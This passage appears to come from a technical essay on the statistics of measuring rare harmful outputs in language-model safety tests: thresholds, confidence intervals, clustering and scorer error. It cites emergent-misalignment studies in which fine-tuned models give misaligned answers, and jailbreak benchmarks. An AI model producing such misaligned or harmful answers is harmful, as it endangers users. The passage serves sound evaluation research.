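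The errors can be much larger when the share is small. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 baseline scores, the baseline's true exceedance rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. If the rate were exactly 1 percent, another 1,000 outputs from the unchanged model would include 17 or more exceedances about 3 percent of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the threshold raises that probability to about 8 percent, so a test that leaves out this uncertainty will produce too many false alarms. A larger baseline batch reduces the problem.

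Tied scores can also make a target rate impossible to reach. If 3 percent of baseline outputs share the highest score, no threshold gives a rate of 1 percent, and the evaluator has to choose between 3 percent and zero.

The more basic weakness is that a quantile identifies outputs that are unusual for the baseline, which may not be harmful. The top 1 percent of a very mild baseline may be harmless, while the threshold from a very harmful one may be so high that nothing can exceed it. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) came close to the second case in *Beyond Average Safety*, where a classifier gave each response a harm probability between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the upper quantiles were near 1.0 whichever training method they used, so they compared medians instead.

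Entesari and Fazlyab also set a separate threshold for each example, relative to a baseline. Their training method limits how many safety examples show more than a fixed fall in the probability that the model assigns to a prepared safe answer. In their main experiments, the limit is a fall of 0.1 in the logarithm of that probability, or about 10 percent, and they tolerate larger falls in 5 percent of the examples. Using a baseline allows for prompts that were already difficult for the model, but it also means that an answer that was already unsafe can stay unsafe without counting as an exceedance.

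### The costs of misses and false alarms

Where someone has to act on the score, for example by blocking an output or sending it to a reviewer, the costs of mistakes can determine the threshold. Suppose the score $p$ is the probability that the output is harmful, a missed harmful output costs $C_m$, and a false alarm costs $C_f$. Leaving the output alone has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

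$$p \ge \frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. A threshold of 0.4 implies that a miss is only 1.5 times as bad, which seems low for serious harm.

The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. For Luo and colleagues' score, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of harmful prompts was 0.045 on data like that used to build the score, but 0.366 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of prompts. The formula also depends on the costs, which are usually guesses.

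I would also be wary of using this threshold to report the rate of harmful outputs, because most of the outputs it flags may be harmless. A threshold of 0.01 makes sense for deciding which outputs a person should read.

### Inherited cut-offs

Most evaluators reuse a published threshold, which lets them compare their rates with earlier ones. Entesari and Fazlyab count a response as harmful when the BeaverTails classifier gives it a probability above 0.4, because the original BeaverTails evaluation used that threshold. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) also takes its cut-offs from earlier emergent-misalignment research.

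The test depends on both the threshold and the score it is applied to. The BeaverTails classifier gives a separate probability for each category of harm, and Entesari and Fazlyab apply the 0.4 threshold to the highest one. OpenAI's moderation service similarly flags a text if the probability for any of seven categories exceeds a preset level, according to *BeaverTails* (2023). Each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of seven categories wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, independently of the others, the service would wrongly flag 6.8 percent of them.

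Researchers can also keep an inherited threshold after changing the scorer it was meant for. Africa and Mani apply the cut-off of 30 to scores from GPT-4o, Nadaf applies it to scores from Qwen2.5-72B, and Bakman and colleagues apply its equivalent on a reversed scale, a harm score of 70, to scores from GPT-5.6 Luna. The three judges may score the same answer differently.

### The coherence condition

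Emergent-misalignment tests use a second cut-off, for coherence, so that incoherent answers from a model damaged by training are not mistaken for malicious ones. In Nadaf's version, an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

If only coherent answers can count as misaligned, the misalignment rate can fall because the model writes fewer coherent answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are coherent and 95 of those are misaligned. Further training damages the model, so that only 200 of 1,000 answers are coherent and 20 of those are misaligned. The share of all answers that are misaligned has fallen from 9.5 to 2 percent, but the share of coherent answers that are misaligned is still 10 percent.

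Africa and Mani avoid this by dividing by the number of coherent answers, which gives 10 percent both times. But that rate can also mislead. If the damage garbles misaligned answers more often than aligned ones, only 8 of the 200 coherent answers might be misaligned, and the rate would fall to 4 percent. It would also be based on a much smaller sample. Evaluators should therefore report the share of coherent answers next to the misalignment rate.

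In one experiment, Nadaf removed a set of internal directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The misalignment rate was 0.0 percent, compared with 27.7 percent without the removal. Average coherence was also higher, at 96.3 compared with 85.9, so the lower misalignment rate was not due to a loss of coherent answers.

Papers also differ on whether a coherence score of exactly 50 passes. Nadaf accepts it, as do Africa and Mani, but Bakman and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues do not. This could matter because a judge may well give 50 often, as it is one of only three points that Africa and Mani's instructions describe ("kind of makes sense but seems confused; rambling").

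### Varying the threshold

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result at several thresholds, which takes little extra work because the evaluator can reuse the existing scores. Africa and Mani ran one in their study of consistency training, which trains a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated samples. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice to make them misaligned, then measured how consistency training changed the misalignment rate in 75 runs.

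| Alignment score below | Mean change in misalignment rate (percentage points) | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 | 74 of 75 |
| 25 | −4.3 | 73 of 75 |
| 30 | −4.3 | 73 of 75 |
| 35 | −6.7 | 72 of 75 |
| 40 | −6.7 | 72 of 75 |

Low alignment scores indicate harmful answers, so a cut-off of 20 is the strictest, and a cut-off of 40 also counts much milder answers. The results for 25 and 30 are identical, as are those for 35 and 40, probably because the judge gave almost no scores between 25 and 29 or between 35 and 39. If so, the five cut-offs amount to only three.

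The results also depend on whether a score of exactly 30 counts. Africa and Mani's standard rule excludes it, whereas Bakman and colleagues include the equivalent harm score of 70. In Africa and Mani's data, raising the cut-off from 30 to 35 brings in the answers that scored 30, and the average effect grows from −4.3 to −6.7 points. Two papers that both appear to use a cut-off of 30 can therefore report different effects, one about 50% larger than the other.

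The stable sign is good evidence that the choice of 30 did not create the improvement. It is weaker than 75 independent confirmations would be, because the runs share 20 baselines, and one unusually high baseline would make several runs look like improvements. These runs were also more uniform than those in the main analysis, where the rate fell in 72 percent of 160 runs.

A change whose sign is the same at every cut-off is weak evidence about the most severe outputs. Every answer that scores below 20 also counts at the other four cut-offs, so the results overlap heavily, and none isolates the worst answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, the number scoring below 20 fell from 30 to 14, while the number scoring 0 rose from 2 to 8. The rate at a cut-off of 20 would fall by 1.6 points, as in the table, even though the worst answers had become four times as common.

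Africa and Mani infer from the growing effect that consistency training mainly removes borderline answers and leaves severe misalignment relatively intact. Supporting that inference requires the starting rate at each cut-off, because severe answers are usually rarer to begin with. About three quarters of the 6.7-point reduction comes from answers that scored between 20 and 39, and the other 1.6 points come from answers that scored below 20. That 1.6-point fall would eliminate most of the answers below 20 if they made up 2 percent of all answers before consistency training, but only a tenth of them if they made up 16 percent.

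Bakman and colleagues varied their threshold over a wider range, from a harm score of 50 to 90. They had fine-tuned four models on advice appropriate in its own context, such as keeping research data. They then tested whether the models gave similar advice where it was harmful, such as keeping app users' private data. The rates changed with the threshold, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and all three subjects tested.

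This is unsurprising for most of these comparisons. At the standard threshold of 70, misalignment on privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent, and such a large effect should survive almost any reasonable threshold. The physical-safety results for the two Llama models are a harder test of robustness, since their rates rose only from 25.8 to 31.4 percent and from 20.9 to 27.2 percent. Testing thresholds up to 90 also gives more information about severe outputs than stopping at the equivalent of 80, as Africa and Mani did.

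### Why a threshold may not transfer

A scorer can still rank outputs fairly well on new data even when its old threshold no longer works. Luo and colleagues measured ranking by the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, which fell from 0.985 on the original data to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. They measured the threshold by the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags with the share of its flags that are correct. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving only the threshold raised it to 0.664.

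Part of that fall comes from a different mix of harmful and benign prompts. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the datasets to contain equal shares of each, a threshold from the original data achieved an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. Two other scoring methods still had larger gaps after the same reweighting.

Quantile thresholds have a similar weakness, since they depend on the benign data staying the same. On WildJailbreak, which has different benign prompts, Luo and colleagues' quantile rule caught 3 percent of harmful prompts, while a threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25 percent.

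Changing the scorer can matter as much as changing the data. Luo and colleagues had two language models judge the same 100 responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard 3 labelled 27 of them harmful, while Qwen3-14B labelled only 14, all of which were among the 27. A substitute they tried for StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 30 percent of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks, and they excluded its results from their conclusions. A threshold that works for one scorer may therefore not work for another, even if the two share a name and scale.

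Online scorers can also change between tests. Perspective, a widely used service that rates text for toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service both run on their operators' computers. If an operator replaces the underlying model, the same text can receive a different score even if the evaluator's code stays the same. An apparent improvement between two test dates might then come entirely from the change in the scorer.

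To guard against this, an evaluator can keep a fixed set of human-labeled outputs and score it again at each test. If the scores change, the evaluator can choose a new threshold that best reproduces the labels. The evaluator can then rescore both the baseline's and the new model's outputs with the current scorer, because new scores cannot safely be compared with old published rates.

Rates from different question sets are not comparable, even with the same scorer and threshold. Nadaf notes that the original emergent-misalignment study found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf therefore reports every rate with its question set and never compares rates across sets.

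### Fixing the threshold and reporting the curve

An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion as well. In the example with ten scores per model, a threshold of 75 made the new version look worse and a threshold of 30 made it look better. To avoid this, evaluators should set the threshold on separate data before scoring the new model and record the exact rule, including the scorer's version, how refusals and incoherent answers are handled, and whether a score equal to the threshold counts.

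The exceedance rate can fall at one threshold and rise at another, so it helps to publish the rate at every threshold. After Entesari and Fazlyab trained Qwen-3.5-4B on safe answers, the share of responses with a harm probability above 0.4 fell from 43.0 to 35.0 percent, but the 90th percentile of the harm probabilities rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The share above 0.72 therefore rose from less than 10 percent to more than 10 percent. This rise could be due to chance, since only about 70 of the 700 responses lie above the 90th percentile, but a reader who saw only the rate at 0.4 would not know about it.

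The curve also shows where the exact threshold hardly matters. For OLMo-3-7B, Eshra and colleagues estimated that 10 percent of responses reach 479 tokens, 1 percent reach 992 and 0.39 percent reach 20,000. Roughly doubling the threshold from 479 to 992 cuts the rate tenfold, but raising it another twentyfold cuts the rate by only about 60 percent. This is probably because responses stuck in a loop continue until the software stops them. If so, any threshold between 992 and 20,000 tokens separates them from ordinary long responses reasonably well.

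Testing at several thresholds requires a correction, just as running a mean test alongside a count test does. Someone who tested all five thresholds in the table at the start of this section, and reported a change if any test showed one, could have a false-alarm rate of up to 6.5 percent instead of 5. With the Bonferroni correction, each test must meet a 1 percent level. At a threshold of 3, that lowers the chance of detecting the change to 86 percent. The test at 4 still needs only two exceedances, so the chance of detection there stays at 96 percent.

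Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the thresholds overlap, as they do here. Higher criticism searches all thresholds and has its own cut-off to account for this. The evaluator can also run a permutation test by repeatedly shuffling which outputs belong to which model, recording the largest difference at any threshold each time, and checking how often it matches or exceeds the largest difference in the real data. If the models gave several responses to each prompt, the shuffle should keep each model's responses to a prompt together.

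## What small samples can and cannot show

Once the evaluator has fixed the threshold, each output either reaches it or does not. If the $n$ outputs are independent and each reaches it with probability $p$, the number of exceedances $X$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For small $p$, the Poisson distribution with the same mean is almost identical and easier to work with.

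The evaluator estimates the rate as $X/n$. Dividing the standard deviation of this estimate by the true rate gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The precision of a rate estimated by plain counting depends on the expected number of exceedances. Four expected exceedances give a relative standard error of 50 percent, 25 give 20 percent, and 100 give 10 percent. Reaching 100 expected exceedances at a rate of one in 10,000 requires a million outputs. Even then, a 95 percent interval extends about 20 percent on either side of the estimate. Some methods estimate rare rates with far fewer samples than plain counting needs.

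### When nothing reaches the threshold

Many safety tests produce no exceedances at all. The estimated rate is then zero, but a model with a low rate could easily have produced the same result. The chance of no exceedances in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

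because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 outputs without an exceedance, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, and excluding a rate of one in a million takes three million outputs. The approximation is slightly pessimistic for very small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the exact limit after 20 trials without a failure as 13.9 percent, where the rule of three gives 15.

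The rule comes from medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper that urged doctors to report an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred.

The limit of $3/n$ is one-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows only a 2.5 percent error at each end, which raises the upper limit to about $3.7/n$. The limit must also be higher when an evaluator runs several tests. If eight behaviours each have a true rate of 0.1 percent and each is tested on a separate batch of 3,000 outputs, the chance that at least one batch contains no exceedances is about 34 percent. For all eight limits to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each must be about $5.1/n$, or 0.17 percent.

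Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours one rate over another. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent is nearly 14 times as likely to pass all 520 as one with a rate of 1 percent. But a model with a rate of 0.05 percent is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all as one with a rate of 0.1 percent. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence that a fairly common harm has become rarer, but almost no evidence of whether a developer has halved a rare one.

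Seeing one harmful output can favour the lower of two possible rates. At a rate of 1 percent, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing just one favours 0.5 percent over 1 percent by nearly 7 to 1. One confirmed harmful output is still enough to show that the model can produce them, while no number of harmless outputs can prove that it can't.

### Intervals for small counts

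The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any count. If there are $x$ exceedances, the lower limit is the rate at which $x$ or more would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. For 10 exceedances in 10,000 outputs, the interval is 0.048 to 0.184 percent, so the true rate could be about half the estimate or nearly twice it. Angell and colleagues give this interval for their 10,000-sample estimates, but their printed upper limit is too small by a factor of ten.

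The more common method relies on the normal distribution. Its interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate.

| Exceedances in 10,000 outputs | Normal 95% interval | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | −0.010% to 0.030% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.038% to 0.162% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
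| 100 | 0.80% to 1.20% | 0.81% to 1.22% |

With no exceedances, the normal interval has zero width, as if the evaluator knew for certain that the rate was zero. With one to three, its lower limit is negative. The interval is also too narrow when the estimate is too low, because a sample that by chance has too few exceedances produces too small a standard error. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 percent and the evaluator draws 3,000 outputs, and so expects three exceedances. The nominal 95 percent interval then contains the true rate only 80 percent of the time. Nearly all of the misses come from samples with zero or one exceedance, where the whole interval lies below the true rate, and underestimating the rate is the worse error in a safety test.

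*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal method for language-model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that this method makes error bars too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. The shortfall is mild because the simulations drew the true accuracy evenly from between 0 and 1. For rare events, the problem persists in much larger samples, as the example with 3,000 outputs shows.

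Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. The Wilson method still uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For 10 exceedances in 10,000 outputs, it gives an interval of 0.054 to 0.184 percent. The upper limit, which matters most for safety, matches Clopper-Pearson's to three decimal places, so either method will do.

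### Comparing two models

Fisher's exact test compares two small counts without a normal approximation. Suppose a baseline and a new version each produce 1,000 outputs, and the baseline has no exceedances while the new version has five. If both had the same rate, each exceedance would be equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that all five came from the new version would be about $(1/2)^5$, or 3 percent. The two-sided p-value also counts the equally unlikely reverse result, so it is about 0.06. If the new version had six exceedances instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.03, which meets the usual 5 percent level.

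For rare events, these p-values hardly depend on the sample size. If one model has zero exceedances and the other has five, the p-value is 0.06 whether each model produced 1,000 outputs or 100,000. If the baseline has one exceedance, the difference is significant only if the new version has at least eight. An evaluator who decided beforehand to look only for increases can use a one-sided test, under which an increase from zero to five is significant.

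Fisher's test never lets the false-alarm rate exceed the chosen level, but the rate is often well below that level, so the test misses some real differences. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian comparison, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible for each model. When the old version has zero exceedances and the new version has five, this comparison gives a 98.4 percent probability that the new version has the higher rate. The starting assumption roughly adds one exceedance to each model's count, which is a large adjustment to a count of zero.

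If both models answer the same prompts once each, McNemar's test can use the pairing. It considers only the prompts on which one model fails and the other doesn't, and tests whether one model accounts for more of those failures. Suppose the baseline fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, and the new version fails on the same 20 and six more. Fisher's test compares 20 failures with 26 and gives a p-value of about 0.46, while McNemar's test compares the zero prompts that only the baseline fails with the six that only the new version fails and gives 0.03. Pairing does not help when the baseline has no failures. If the new version then fails on five prompts, both tests give about 0.06.

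Detecting a moderate change in a rare rate takes many outputs. Miller's formula for planning a comparison divides the variance of the difference by the square of the smallest change worth detecting. For independent outputs and a doubling from $p$ to $2p$, the variance per output is about $p+2p$ and the change is $p$. An 80 percent chance of detection in a two-sided 5 percent test then requires

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{3p}{p^2}\approx\frac{23.5}{p}$$

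outputs from each model. Fisher's test needs slightly more, about $25/p$. For a baseline rate of one in 1,000, that is 25,000 outputs per model, with about 25 exceedances expected from the baseline and 50 from the new version. For one in 10,000, it is 250,000 per model. If earlier tests have already established the baseline rate precisely, the new version alone needs about $12/p$.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example of detecting a three-point difference in average scores. A thousand questions are far too few to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, because the expected number of harmful outputs rises only from one to two.

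Evaluators also can't keep adding outputs until the difference becomes significant, because each new check is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential tests use cut-offs that account for repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test from robotics that needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than the alternatives, with the same error control and power.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

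All these calculations assume independent outputs, but a prompt that has produced one harmful response is more likely than others to produce another. The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence. It is 0 if every prompt has the same harm probability, and 1 if each prompt's responses are either all harmful or all harmless. If all the harm comes from a few prompts whose responses are each harmful with probability $h$, then $\rho$ is roughly $h$.

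With $m$ responses to each prompt, the variance of the overall rate is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent outputs. Dividing the number of outputs by this factor gives the effective sample size. For 200 prompts, 50 responses each and a correlation of 0.2,

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1+49\times0.2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10.8}\approx930.$$

The standard error is 3.3 times what it would be for 10,000 independent outputs. More responses to the same 200 prompts would barely reduce it, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $200/0.2=1{,}000$.

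Correlations in practice can be higher than 0.2. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.30 and 0.77 for AI agents run up to 64 times on each question of two tests of research and reasoning. At 0.77, the 10,000 outputs would carry as much information as about 260 independent ones. Failures were common on these ability tests, so the figures may not apply to rare harm.

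A clean result can be misleading when harmful outputs cluster on a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a harmful response and the other 99 never do, for an overall rate of 1 percent. A random set of 200 prompts will contain none of the dangerous ones 13 percent of the time. An evaluator who sampled each prompt 50 times would then see 10,000 harmless outputs and conclude from the rule of three that the rate is below 0.03 percent. Applying the rule to the 200 prompts instead gives a safer upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the share of prompts that are dangerous.

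Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. To calculate it when every prompt has the same number of responses, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the prompts' exceedance rates by the square root of the number of prompts. Miller applied the general formula to benchmarks with groups of related questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

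Another option is to resample by prompt. The evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all 50 responses to each, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the recalculated rates forms the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this and for the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and McNemar calculations.

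Both remedies need exceedances from a reasonable number of prompts. If none of the 200 prompts produces one, every resample gives zero and the interval again has no width. If all the exceedances come from a single prompt, the resampling interval runs from zero to three times the estimate, but the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for one dangerous prompt is more than five times the estimate. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered normal intervals were too narrow in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster was accurate at every sample size, though it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

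Whether to correct for clustering depends on what the rate is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only the 200 prompts matter, the differences between them are not sampling error, and with a correlation of 0.2 the 10,000 outputs give about as much precision as 12,500 independent ones. A claim about how the model responds to users needs the wider interval that corrects for clustering, as well as prompts that represent what users ask.

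### More prompts or more responses

With a fixed budget of $B$ responses spread evenly over $k$ prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the budget, so the best design for an overall rate is as many prompts as possible with one response each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-question variance five times the within-question one. Running 100 questions four times each gives a 68 percent lower standard error than running 10 questions 40 times each.

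*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways to spend an evaluation budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that was based on a small pilot study and spent the budget on new questions first. Once the new questions ran out, varying the wording of the instructions reduced the error further. But on a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered more than adding questions or varying the wording.

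Repeating the same prompt adds especially little information at temperature 0. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calls to software tools, and ran each task ten times. The outcome varied between runs for only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Small changes in wording left average accuracy nearly the same but altered which tasks succeeded. However, rewordings of one request still belong to one cluster and can't replace new requests.

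Studying a model's behaviour on individual prompts requires several responses to each one, and rarer behaviour requires more. Larsen estimates that a single response gives the wrong label for 7.6 percent of prompts. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, which agree with the prompt's usual label 95 percent of the time, and ten or more for deployment decisions. Samples of this size are enough to show how a model usually responds to a prompt, but far too small to find its rare harmful responses.

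### Ten thousand responses to each prompt

Angell and colleagues ran their repeated-sampling experiment on five models and collected more than three million responses from each. The table gives the share of the 313 prompts that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
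| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test identifies Llama-3.2-1B as the least safe model but can't distinguish between the other four. Their percentages correspond to five, five, three and one harmful responses, and even the difference between five and one has a p-value of about 0.2 in Fisher's test. With 10,000 responses per prompt, even the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of prompts. The two columns differ in temperature as well as the number of responses, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

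Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 responses per prompt. Such a reversal can occur because the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful response after $m$ draws is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^m$ over all prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability that a single response to prompt $i$ is harmful. At $m=1$ this average is the overall harm rate, which can come mostly from a few prompts with high $p_i$. At large $m$, prompts with low $p_i$ count almost as much as those with high $p_i$.

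Two hypothetical models illustrate this. Model A responds harmfully half the time to 5 percent of prompts and one time in a million to the rest. Model B responds harmfully half the time to 1 percent of prompts and one time in 1,000 to another 50 percent. With one response per prompt, A responds harmfully to about 2.5 percent of prompts and B to about 0.6 percent. After 1,000 responses per prompt, A has given at least one harmful response to about 5 percent of prompts and B to about 33 percent. Model B is therefore safer for people who ask once, but less safe than A against someone who keeps asking.

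Llama-3.1-8B never gave a harmful response to 26 percent of the prompts, but by the rule of three, each of those prompts could still have a harm probability of up to 0.03 percent. Lowering that limit to three in a million would take a million responses per prompt, or 313 million for each model.

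## How scorer errors distort a rare count

The intervals and tests for small counts treat every verdict as correct, but scorers miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. A larger sample does not reduce these error rates, and when harm is rare, the wrong flags can outnumber the right ones.

### The measured rate

Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful outputs, $Se$ the scorer's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that the scorer flags, is $1-Sp$. The measured rate $m$ adds the correct flags to the wrong ones:

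$$m = Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi).$$

Suppose 0.1 percent of outputs are harmful, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the scorer flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19 percent, which is 90 percent too high. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give this example to explain why they watch false positives so closely. Each day, their system estimates the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks a given policy.

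The table keeps the same scorer and varies the true rate.

| True rate | Measured rate | Error | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | −9% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.00% | about 0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% | 8% |
| 0 | 0.10% | | 0% |

A scorer with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity misses a tenth of harmful outputs, which can lower the measured rate by only that share. Its false positives add about 0.1 percentage points, however rare the harm is. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the measured rate would still be about 50 percent too high even if sensitivity fell to 50 percent. With sensitivity at 90 percent and specificity at 99 percent, the measured rate would be 1.09 percent, about eleven times the true rate.

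False positives also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the measured rate rises from 0.19 to 0.28 percent, an increase of only 47 percent. Detecting the doubling then requires about 46,000 outputs from each model by Miller's planning formula, compared with 23,500 with a perfect scorer.

The problem is worse for the metric Angell and colleagues use, the share of prompts with at least one flagged response in 10,000. A scorer that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would count most harmless prompts as harmful.

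### Noise in graded scores

A scorer that gives graded scores can be right on average and still inflate the count. In the earlier baseline, true scores follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. If the scorer adds random noise with average 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to each score, the expected average is still 0, but the standard deviation of the measured scores rises to $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$. The share of scores that reach 3 then rises from 0.135 to 0.36 percent.

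Noise moves scores in both directions, but it inflates the count because far more outputs lie just below the threshold than above it. Of 100,000 outputs, 135 have a true score of at least 3, the threshold. Noise pushes 42 of these below it and about 270 other outputs above it, so three quarters of the measured exceedances are false positives. Nearly nine in ten of these false positives have true scores between 2 and 3. Dobi and colleagues similarly find that their labeller's false positives are mostly borderline material and rarely harmless. The inflation grows with the threshold. At a threshold of 4, the same noise multiplies the number of exceedances by more than five.

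In the example with 2,000 outputs and a rare harmful group, this noise lowers the count test's chance of detection from 93 to 76 percent if the evaluator scores the baseline with the same noisy scorer. The mean test's chance of detecting the small shift falls only from 99.8 to 99.1 percent. If the evaluator instead uses the expected count of 2.7 from careful human scores, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm 59 percent of the time.

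Scoring each output several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. Four independent ratings halve its standard deviation, which lowers the exceedance rate to 0.18 percent but takes four times as much scoring. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one rating to the next. If a judge always misreads a certain kind of answer, the average will contain the same mistake.

Scorer noise can also bias the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a scorer can only err upwards on an output that should score 0, so a model that mostly refuses will get an average that is too high.

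One extreme scoring error distorts the mean much more than the count. If a software fault records one of the 2,000 scores as 200, the mean rises by 0.1, as much as if every output had scored 0.1 higher. The count rises by only one, which matters little when the test needs seven exceedances. It matters more at a threshold of 4, where two exceedances are enough, so an evaluator should read those outputs before relying on the count.

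### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows the scorer's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{m+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The numerator subtracts the false positives expected if every output were harmless, and the denominator allows for missed cases. With 190 flags in 100,000 outputs,

$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.0019-0.001}{0.9-0.001}=0.0010,$$

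which recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent.

In a small sample the estimate can be negative. With 2,000 outputs and the same scorer, the evaluator expects two false positives, so a sample with zero or one flags gives a rate below zero. This happens 11 percent of the time even though the model produces harmful outputs. Evaluators usually report zero instead, but that zero is no more evidence of safety than any other clean result.

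The more serious difficulty is that the evaluator has to estimate the error rates too. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the scorer flagged one. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.003 to 0.56 percent. With a measured rate of 0.19 percent, the true rate could then be anything from zero to 0.21 percent. Dobi and colleagues show that, for rare violations, most of the error in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so they use most of their checks on harmless items. Even after 100,000 checks of harmless outputs, the corrected rate from another 100,000 outputs has a standard error of about 19 percent of its value, compared with 10 percent for a perfect scorer.

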